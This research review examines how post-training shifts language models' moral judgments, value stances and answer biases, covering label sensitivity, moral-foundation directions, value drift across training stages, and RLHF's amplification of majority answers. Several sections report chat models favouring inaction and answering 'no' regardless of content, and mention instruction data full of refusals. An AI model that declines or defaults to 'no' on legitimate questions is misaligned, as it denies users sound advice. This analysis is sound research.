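Binz and colleagues tested this explanation by ignoring the probabilities and checking only whether each model's most likely answer matched the person's. This accuracy also fell after post-training, across model families, sizes and types of post-training. Sharpening alone would leave the most likely answer unchanged, so post-training must have changed that answer on some questions.

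This rules out sharpening as the only cause but does not show how much sharpening contributes. The check also covers only experiments with a fixed set of choices. A more informative test would be to flatten each chat model's probabilities, as Meister and colleagues did with survey answers, and measure how much of the gap in log loss remains.

The gap was largest in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are trained to imitate human text. On reasoning tasks, people rely on shortcuts and make systematic mistakes. A base model can reproduce these mistakes, but developers train chat models to avoid them. If so, some of the lost resemblance is intentional, since few users want an assistant that repeats human mistakes in logic.

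### How much of this concerns morality

Very little of Psych-201 is about moral judgment. The study list includes about 110 experiments added since an earlier version of the dataset, and it classifies only two as moral: the Moral Machine and a set of dilemmas about acting versus not acting. Most of the others concern risky choices, language, economic games and learning from rewards. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models match people less closely in every domain, but the size of the effect varied by domain and model. The overall averages of 0.11 and 0.14 should therefore not be read as estimates for moral judgment.

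Binz and colleagues also used the dataset to test whether describing a person helps a model predict that person. They placed a short mock interview before the transcript, giving details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect on prediction ranged from $d = -0.02$ to $d = 0.02$ for both base and chat models. Such descriptions may still help a model imitate the average of a group, which the researchers did not test.

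### A preference for inaction and for "no"

The second moral experiment in that list comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, who compared chat models with people and then looked for the origin of the differences. Cheung and Maier are also co-authors of the Psych-201 study, so the two projects share some data, although they tested models in different ways. The paper contains four studies:

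| Study | People | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, a representative US sample | 22 realistic dilemmas |
| 2 | 474 | Moral dilemmas with the question reworded |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts |
| 4 | – | Three versions of Llama 3.1 compared |

The four chat models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the 22 dilemmas in study 1 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. These set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

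On the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and they did so more often than people did. They exaggerated a human tendency that psychologists call omission bias, which is to judge harm caused by one's own action as worse than equal harm that one merely allows.

On the common-good problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but again almost only when the altruistic option was to change nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a job that helps many people.

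The models' apparent preference for inaction in moral dilemmas could reflect a tendency to answer "no", since answering "no" to "Should you do it?" also means choosing inaction. To separate the two, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions in study 2 so that the same course of action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no" answer. The preference for inaction remained, but most of the models also tended to answer "no" whether it meant acting or not. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the researchers had named GPT-4o as the exception.

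For example, suppose a person is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. 404 Media reports that on the Reddit dilemmas of study 3, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

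Both biases can distort measurements of how often a model agrees with people. If six in ten people would leave the call, a model that answers "no" to both questions agrees with the minority under the first wording and the majority under the second. A benchmark that uses only one wording would record one of these results as the model's moral view.

In study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1, its chat version, and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model showed neither. Centaur also showed neither, which suggests that not all further training produces them. In an interview with Dolan, Maier blamed the biases on attempts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

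This explanation is plausible, but study 4 compares only the start and end of a long process, so it cannot show whether the biases came from the example answers in instruction tuning, the preference data, or an attempt to make the model more cautious. It also covers only one model line.

The two studies suggest different ways post-training can make a model less like people. Binz and colleagues think post-training removes human errors from reasoning tasks, whereas Cheung and colleagues found that it adds an error people hardly make and strengthens one they already make.

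### When the labels decide

Any comparison of this kind assumes that an answer reflects the content of the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this assumption on Takemoto's early Moral Machine study. They reproduced the published factor weights for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model almost exactly, using 50,000 dilemmas. They then changed details that should not matter:

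- They swapped the labels, so that the option printed first was "Case 2" and the other was "Case 1".
- They left the labels in place and swapped the scenarios.
- They replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

With the labels swapped, the model was strongly biased toward "Case 1" regardless of its content. With letters as labels, it almost always chose "(B)" or declined to choose. The dilemmas were the same, but the factor weights almost entirely reversed, so a researcher who used letters would have reported nearly opposite moral preferences.

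A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the test is unbalanced. Oh and Demberg found that the original procedure distributed features unevenly across the two labels. Suppose choosing "(B)" would save the young in 60% of the dilemmas that pit young against old. A model that always answers "(B)" would then spare the young in 60% of them and the old in 40%, giving a factor weight for age of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. When the researchers generated balanced dilemmas, some models no longer had significant preferences on several factors and seemed to be choosing at random.

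Oh and Demberg's evidence is a strong reason to distrust the factor weights of small models. It may also help explain why the average small model in Takemoto's later study was further from human judgments than a coin flip would be. But their conclusion that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld is too broad, because their most detailed evidence comes from one small and now old chat model. The models were also accurate on simpler scenarios without a dilemma, whichever prompt the researchers used. The choice of prompt therefore probably matters most in contested cases, where a model has the least reason to favour either option.

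Post-training may change which answer label a model prefers without changing its moral preferences. If a base model favours "(A)" and the chat model made from it favours "(B)", the difference will look like a change in values unless the test balances how often each answer appears under each label.

### Separating a model's stance from its choice of words

Even with perfectly balanced scenarios, a model may answer "no" to a yes-or-no question because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself, or its position, which is usually second in "Answer yes or no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured these influences separately in ten recent chat models, using 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas, most of them from the materials of Cheung and colleagues.

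Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Let $d$ be the probability that the model backs a course when "yes" is the answer in its favour, minus the probability when "no" is. A consistent model has a $d$ of zero. If $d_{\text{yes}}$ is the value with "yes" printed first and $d_{\text{no}}$ the value with "no" printed first, the influence of the word and that of its position are

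$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} + d_{\text{no}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yes}} - d_{\text{no}})$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, $d_{\text{yes}}$ was −0.91, meaning that the model backed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when doing so required it to say "yes". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so printing "no" first would reverse the position effect and shrink the difference to −0.49. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting things, which suggests that its apparent tendency to disapprove was mostly a bias toward the word "no".

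GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning turned off, it had a difference of only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary consistency test, yet it favoured the approving verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral. But when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, this effect shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

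All of Huang's models were finished chat models, so the study does not show what post-training does. It does provide a way to reconsider the comparison in study 4. Huang found that the biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view, and described this pattern with a simple equation:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

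Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the model supports the course of action under the two wordings, $\theta$ is its underlying stance, $m$ is the effect of the wording, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The smaller $s$ is, the closer $p_+$ and $p_-$ tend to be to 0 or 1 rather than to one half. Huang's estimates of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

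Suppose two models are both undecided ($\theta = 0$) and have the same slight pull towards "no" ($m = -0.2$). If the first hedges ($s = 0.9$), its answers differ by 11 percentage points between the two wordings. If the second is decisive ($s = 0.1$), its answers differ by 76 points. The second model appears much more biased than the first, although both have the same pull towards "no".

This may have happened with Llama 3.1. Its base model may have had a weak bias toward "no" that was hard to see because its answers were uncertain, and post-training may have made the answers firmer without adding any new bias. It is equally possible that post-training created the bias, as Cheung and colleagues believe. Researchers would have to estimate $m$ and $s$ for both versions to tell which explanation is right. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, but hardly to someone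 asking a chatbot for advice, because the advice is inconsistent either way.

### A prompt that only one of the models can read properly

Chat models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models have no template, so researchers who want to give both kinds of model the same prompt have to use raw text, which is unfamiliar to the chat model.

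Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, discovered how misleading this can be while studying whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, a hospital will get a bonus if its average waiting time is below 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. The model either plays Dana, the employee who has to enter the figure, or judges what Dana should do. The study measures how much more probability the model gives to the rule-breaking option when it acts than when it judges. Each scenario also has a version without the bonus or any other pressure, and on these versions the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters gave the following results:

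| Model | Prompt | Acting minus judging |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Raw text | +0.024 |
| Chat model | Raw text | −0.038 |
| Chat model | Its own chat template | +0.055 |

The third row has the opposite sign from the first two, which alone would suggest that post-training made the model more careful when it acts. The rows come from partly different sets of scenarios, but the same reversal occurred when Reblitz-Richardson used the same 310 scenarios in both formats to test the version of Olmo 3 that had just finished supervised fine-tuning. Its difference was −0.019 with raw text and +0.033 with the template.

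Raw text also made the chat model less likely to answer. Reblitz-Richardson counted a model as engaged with a scenario if it gave at least half its probability to the available option letters. The base model engaged with 359 of 397 scenarios, and the chat model with only 242. With its own template, the chat model engaged with all 586 scenarios in a larger set.

The distortion varies between models. The sign also reversed for Tülu 3, which comes from the same developer as Olmo 3, but not for Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to check each model separately. Giving each model its preferred format isn't a complete solution, because any difference could then come from the format. Reblitz-Richardson reports the base model's figures only as a description and does not claim they are comparable with the chat model's.

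The study compares each model with its own judgment, so these numbers don't measure agreement with people. But many studies of moral agreement also use the probability of an option letter as the model's answer, so comparisons with human answers could go wrong in the same way.

### Which findings hold up

The Psych-201 result holds fairly well when the prompt format changes. Binz and colleagues gave all the models raw text in their main analysis, then repeated it for the instruction-tuned models with those models' own templates. The templates made these models' predictions worse, particularly in the Qwen 3 family. The base models predicted better in the main analysis even though it used the format that favoured the chat models.

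Still, the transcript of a stranger's experiment is an unusual input for a chat model in any format, because it is neither a request nor a conversation. The reasoning models were also at a disadvantage because the score uses the probability of the response exactly where it occurs in the transcript, so they could not reason before answering. The study therefore supports the conclusion that post-training makes models somewhat worse at predicting people's behaviour from a transcript. It is much weaker evidence on whether a chat model's advice on a moral problem is further from what people would say than the base model's answer.

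The biases that Cheung and colleagues found in chat models are also reasonably well supported. They appeared in several models, on different dilemmas and in two preregistered studies. Huang found large inconsistencies in newer models too, although the causes varied by model and reasoning often reduced them. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, extended reasoning reduced the difference between "yes" and "no" by about 0.70.

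The claim that post-training created these biases is less certain, because it assumes that the base model is really unbiased. A base model will also appear unbiased if it does not clearly favour any answer or does not fully process the question. Cheung and colleagues' use of Llama 3.1 counts in their favour, because its chat version did not show the reversal that raw text caused in Olmo 3. However, that evidence comes from a different task, and a second matched pair of base and chat models would be more convincing.

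### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can avoid most of these problems with checks that the studies above have already tried separately:

- They should read the same quantity from both models, normally the probabilities of the options, and test the chat model both with raw text and with its template. A difference that changes sign between the two is not a finding about training.
- They should report how much probability each model gives to the available options, and compare the two only on questions that both of them actually answer.
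- They should vary the labels, the order of the options and the direction of the question independently, then average over all the combinations.
- They should separate a change in confidence from a change in the preferred answer, by reporting accuracy next to log loss or by adjusting both models to a similar level of confidence.

Researchers also need a control question, because a model that ignores the scenario can easily be mistaken for a neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson explicitly told each chat model to take the rule-breaking option, and the answers shifted by 0.50 to 0.62 in probability, which showed that the test could detect a large effect. A base model may not follow instructions, but researchers could give it cases with an obvious answer, like those on which Oh and Demberg found chat models to be reliable. If the base model fails those, its even split on a difficult dilemma is not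 evidence of its moral views.

Letting chat models answer in free text avoids many of the problems with labels. Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the statements. The models chose one course of action in about 97.5% of their replies, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both classified. The decisions also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This method is hard to use with a base model, which may continue the story instead of making a decision.

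Another option is to leave the base model out. After supervised fine-tuning, a model can use the chat template, so researchers can give it and every later version exactly the same prompt. They can also compare two chat models that different developers made from the same base. Both designs can isolate later differences without requiring any model to answer in a format it was not trained to use, but neither shows what the first stage of post-training did to the base model.

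## Which training stage moves a model's values

Instruction tuning appears to have the most influence on a chat model's positions on contested public questions. Preference tuning on the usual public datasets changes those positions less, although it can change them drastically when the preferred and rejected answers take opposite sides. Before either kind of tuning, pretraining gives the model a rough ability to distinguish different kinds of moral concern.

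### What pretraining supplies

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts inside seven base models and the seven chat models made from them. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The study used Moral Foundations Theory from psychology, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity and disgust).

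A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out how a layer represents care, Yu and colleagues gave the model more than 200 one-sentence scenes of harm or cruelty, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who fumbles with their groceries. They also gave it a similar number of scenes in which someone only breaks a social convention. They averaged the activations at the last token of each scene and took the difference:

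$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{convention}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{convention}} \rVert}, \qquad s = v \cdot h$$

The vector $v$ is the direction for care, and $s$ is the score of a new text with activations $h$. The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to find the directions. If $v$ captures care, posts about care should score higher than non-moral posts. The method needs only the model's activations on each post, so it avoids the difficulty of getting a base model to answer questions.

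In every base model, each of the five foundations had a direction that separated posts about that foundation from non-moral posts in at least one layer. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone teaches a model something about moral categories, but the separation is weak. In the median base model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty did so 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, the non-moral posts scored higher in a third of the layers.

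The five directions are also not equally distinct. Loyalty and authority were nearly the same in all 14 models, and in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care. Yu and colleagues take their results as support for theories that morality has several irreducible dimensions. The overlaps suggest three dimensions rather than five: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority.

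A separable direction shows that a model represents what a text is about, but not how much weight the model gives loyalty when it conflicts with fairness. Two models with identical directions could give opposite verdicts on the same case. Yu and colleagues also tested what happened when they added each direction to the activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. Adding the care direction raised the care score and subtracting it lowered the score, and the response was close to linear for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The directions can therefore influence answers, but this doesn't prove that a model normally relies on them.

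Training can also change a model's output without a clear change in the information its activations hold. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a version of Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's success rate at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but a classifier that read the same information from the activations showed no clear decline.

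### What post-training does to the directions

Post-training changed the moral directions differently in each model family. It widened the separation for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it narrowed the separation for all five foundations by 0.09 to 0.34. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the separation changed by no more than 0.14 for any foundation. Yu and colleagues measured these changes at the layer where the base model had separated the posts best, so part of the decline in Qwen could be due to the separation moving to another layer.

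The steering results showed the same split between the two model families. On the five-point questionnaire, adding a steering vector one fifth the size of a typical activation moved the base Mistral's score by about 0.03 points and the chat version's by about 0.5. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced the effect to between a quarter and a half of its original size.

In the smaller Llama, the internal features that best matched the moral directions also changed, from fairness and loyalty in the base model to care and sanctity in the chat model. However, the researchers extracted the two sets of features with tools that other teams had trained on different text, which could account for some of the change. All these studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they can't show which stage of post-training caused the changes.

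### How quickly instruction tuning sets a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves so that they could measure the effect of each stage separately. They started from four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and saved checkpoints throughout instruction tuning and preference tuning. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries.

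The model answered each question five times in free text. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged its probabilities for the three labels. If $v_s(t)$ is the average share of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$, the drift magnitude over a training stage is

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start})$$

Drift time measures how soon the change happens. It is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means the share got there within the first 9% of the stage's steps. When the magnitude is close to zero, the drift time means little because the share hardly changed.

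Bhatia and colleagues compared the instruction datasets WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised support by 0.15.

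These shifts match the stances in the datasets. Among the examples related to the 550 questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Some of the early change may come from a base model learning to answer instead of rambling, but that would not explain why the two datasets pushed the same model in different directions. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and the model learned their stances as a side effect.

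Of the 500 "neutral" WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% gave both sides. A model trained on these examples may mostly have learned to decline, which doesn't bring its answers closer to the range of views held by a divided public.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Starting from the instruction-tuned models, Bhatia and colleagues applied three kinds of preference tuning. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF. SimPO is a relative of DPO that does not compare the model with its earlier self. With UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, the share of supportive answers changed as follows:

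| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

DPO also raised the opposing share by 0.06 to 0.10 on each topic, and SimPO's shift on immigration was slightly larger than the one Alpaca caused during instruction tuning. Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall effect as "minimal to no value drift", which is too strong given these shifts. But every change in the table is much smaller than the 0.38 that WildChat produced.

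The researchers' explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly express the same values and differ in length, tone or style. The DPO formula shows why this matters. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose both answers favour immigration. Making the model more favourable to immigration would raise both fractions by about the same amount, and the increases would cancel. Only a change that separates the two answers, such as a preference for longer ones, lowers the loss.

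Ordinary preference tuning can still have a measurable effect. Reblitz-Richardson compared successive Olmo 3 checkpoints in scenarios without any pressure to break a rule. The models leaned more towards breaking the rule when acting than when judging, and this gap was 0.021 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.033 after DPO and 0.039 after RLVR. The increase at the DPO stage was statistically clear and was not just a result of firmer answers, but it was only about one percentage point.

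### When the two answers take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues then tested their explanation by widening the difference in values. They had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one experiment the supportive answer was always the preferred one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. The table shows how much the preferred stance gained in Llama-3-3B after instruction tuning on WildChat:

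| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO now moved stances further than instruction tuning had, which confirms that DPO itself does not cause the small effect seen with ordinary preference data. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a model's existing stances and only partly instils new ones. That fits the immigration results reasonably well, but on abortion the model shifted almost entirely from neutral to opposed.

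The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. The researchers used the recommended settings for each, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's larger effect may come from larger steps. PPO's apparent lack of effect also depended on the starting point. After instruction tuning on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54, both more than DPO did. The paper prints identical magnitudes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B in this condition, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which model these figures belong to.

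The contrast may arise because PPO learns from answers the model itself produces. A model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral will rarely write an opposing answer, so PPO has few to reward. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more readily.

### Whether the method or the order matters

In *Value Drifts*, instruction tuning always came first, so its large effect could be due to its position and not to the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently and trained 11 copies of a Llama base model on mixtures ranging from all Republican to all Democratic answers. The resulting models had very different leanings, and the researchers then trained them again on new mixtures.

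A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture (between 40% and 60% Democratic answers) made models side with the two parties equally often, whichever party they had favoured before. With DPO, balanced data left each model's leaning almost unchanged, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. With some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers, no mixture restored the balance in certain models.

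The training method therefore matters as well as the order. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in its training data, regardless of what it said before. DPO starts from the model's existing probabilities and rewards changes relative to them, so balanced pairs push equally in both directions and leave the model's earlier leaning unchanged. This also fits with *Value Drifts*, where DPO had large effects because every pair on a topic pushed in the same direction.

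Measurements of internal structure support the same conclusion. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved a model's representations further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning largely preserved the existing structure.

This inheritance makes it hard to study preference tuning on its own, since two models can start it with different values. One remedy is to keep values out of the instruction data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used a language model to flag every instruction example that touched on any of 66 values, discarded those examples, and trained its starting models on 19,748 of the rest before applying DPO.

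### What one should do and what people would do

Post-training may also affect whether a model can distinguish how people behave from how they should behave. For *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), Kim, Kwon and colleagues wrote scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime. The culprit ranges from a stranger to a close relative, and the crime from minor to critical. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

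Six chat models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged it right to report the culprit in over 90% of cases on average, but predicted that people would do so only about half the time. The predicted rate fell sharply when the culprit was a friend or relative. Even so, the models' own decisions about whether to report stayed close to their judgments of what was right.

To see whether post-training contributes to this gap, Kim and colleagues compared instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned versions of OLMo at two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The four models differed widely:

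| Question | Lowest share of "yes" | Highest share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report? | 58% | 99% |
| Do people report? | 11% | 78% |
| Do you report? | 53% | 99% |

One of the four models judged reporting to be right in 84% of cases but predicted that people would report in only 11%. For a second, the figures were 77% and 13%. A third predicted that people would report in 75% of cases but judged reporting to be right in only 58%. Each model's own decisions were closer to its judgments of what is right than to its predictions of what people would do.

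Kim and colleagues conclude that the type of post-training and the size of the model may both influence the gap. The experiment can't establish more than that, because it did not include a base model and the instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned OLMo models are the end points of two whole training pipelines. It therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the other differences between those pipelines.

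The study also does not show which predictions were right. Four annotators judged whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the scenarios, which is a poor check on predictions of what people would do. If close ties do make people stay silent, a model that always recommends reporting could agree with most people's principles but match their conduct poorly.

### Why older studies found large shifts after RLHF

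The finding that preference tuning changes little seems to conflict with older reports of large shifts after RLHF, such as the change in opinions expressed by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Part of the conflict comes from the label "RLHF model". Researchers who compare a base model with a finished model under that label measure the effect of all post-training, including any instruction tuning, so the shift they find may be real but not come from the preference stage.

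The preference data may also have differed. Public datasets like UltraFeedback contain little disagreement about values, but a company can tell its raters to prefer answers that take a particular position on abortion or refuse certain requests. Such data would resemble the widened pairs in *Value Drifts*, which moved stances by up to 0.90. Samway and colleagues also found that the effect of DPO on moral reasoning depended on the preference dataset.

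A third reason is that many older studies recorded the probabilities of multiple-choice options, while Bhatia and colleagues classified free text. Those probabilities can change a lot when a model's answers become firmer, even if its most common stance stays the same.

The largest models in *Value Drifts* have 8 billion parameters, and the results might not carry over to models a hundred times that size. The paper measures how far stances move but doesn't compare them with human opinion, so it can't show whether any training stage brought a model closer to human opinion. Stances on policy also differ from verdicts on particular cases. A model could become more supportive of immigration and still judge a man who lies on a visa form as it did before.

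Using GPT-4o as the grader is a smaller concern. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases. But two graders can share a misunderstanding, as seems to have happened with the topic of racism. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-3B towards opposing racism, the share of answers labelled as supporting it rose by 0.18, slightly more than the share labelled as opposing it did. This more likely happened because the phrase "supporting the topic of racism" confused the grader or the model that wrote the training answers than because the training made the model racist.

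The older and newer findings may even describe the same values at different points in their history. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003 and WildChat's from GPT-3.5, both of which had already been through OpenAI's post-training. A base model trained on either dataset can pick up the effects of someone else's RLHF before its own preference tuning begins. Liu and colleagues observed this directly in student models, which took on a teacher's political leaning even when the teacher's training examples contained no explicit opinion questions.

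## Why optimising for preferences favours the majority answer

Preference tuning can turn a narrow majority among raters into a near-certain answer from the model. This follows from the mathematics of RLHF and DPO, and would happen even if the reward model captured people's preferences perfectly. The size of the effect depends on a setting called β and on the starting model. Some of the narrowing in the range of answers that researchers measure in chat models happens earlier, during instruction tuning. A model that always gives the majority answer may still serve its users well on average.

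### From votes to rewards

Suppose raters read about someone who skipped a sister's wedding, followed by two replies. One reply calls the choice acceptable and the other calls it unacceptable, and 60% of the raters prefer the first. RLHF has to turn such votes into a score, or reward, for each reply. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write it as

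$$P(\text{reply 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards. If $p$ is the share of raters who prefer reply 1, the difference in reward is

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60/40 vote gives a reward difference of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. A 51/49 vote gives 0.04 and a 99/1 vote gives 4.6. Anyone who knew the rewards could still work out the original split.

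### From rewards to answers

Developers next train the language model to earn higher rewards, and the split in people's preferences is lost. If reward were the only aim, the model would do best by always giving the higher-scoring reply, even after a 51/49 vote. Each percentage point of probability moved from the lower-scoring reply to the higher-scoring one adds the same amount to the expected reward, so the expected reward is highest when the higher-scoring reply has a probability of 100%.

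Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the starting model gives reply 1 and $q$ the probability after training. Training maximises

$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2 - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $q = q_0$ and grows as the two move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

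$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}$$

With any number of possible replies $y$, the best policy is the starting probability times the exponential of reward over β, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

In the wedding example, the model's final odds are its starting odds times the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the starting model is evenly divided and β is 1, the final odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60/40 vote. If β is 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the model calls the choice acceptable about 98% of the time. It still agrees with the majority, but the absolute difference from the raters rises to 0.38, and the entropy of its answers drops from 0.67 to 0.09.

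Values of β this low are common. *More RLHF, More Trust* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, following the recommended settings of open-source software. However, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a published β has the effect calculated here only if the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale.

DPO has the same problem as RLHF because it aims at the same best policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in its analysis.

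### The pull of the starting model

A β of 1 reproduces the vote only if the starting model is evenly divided. The table shows how often the trained model gives the majority answer after the same 60/40 vote, for different starting points:

| Majority answer before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |
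| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | 97% |

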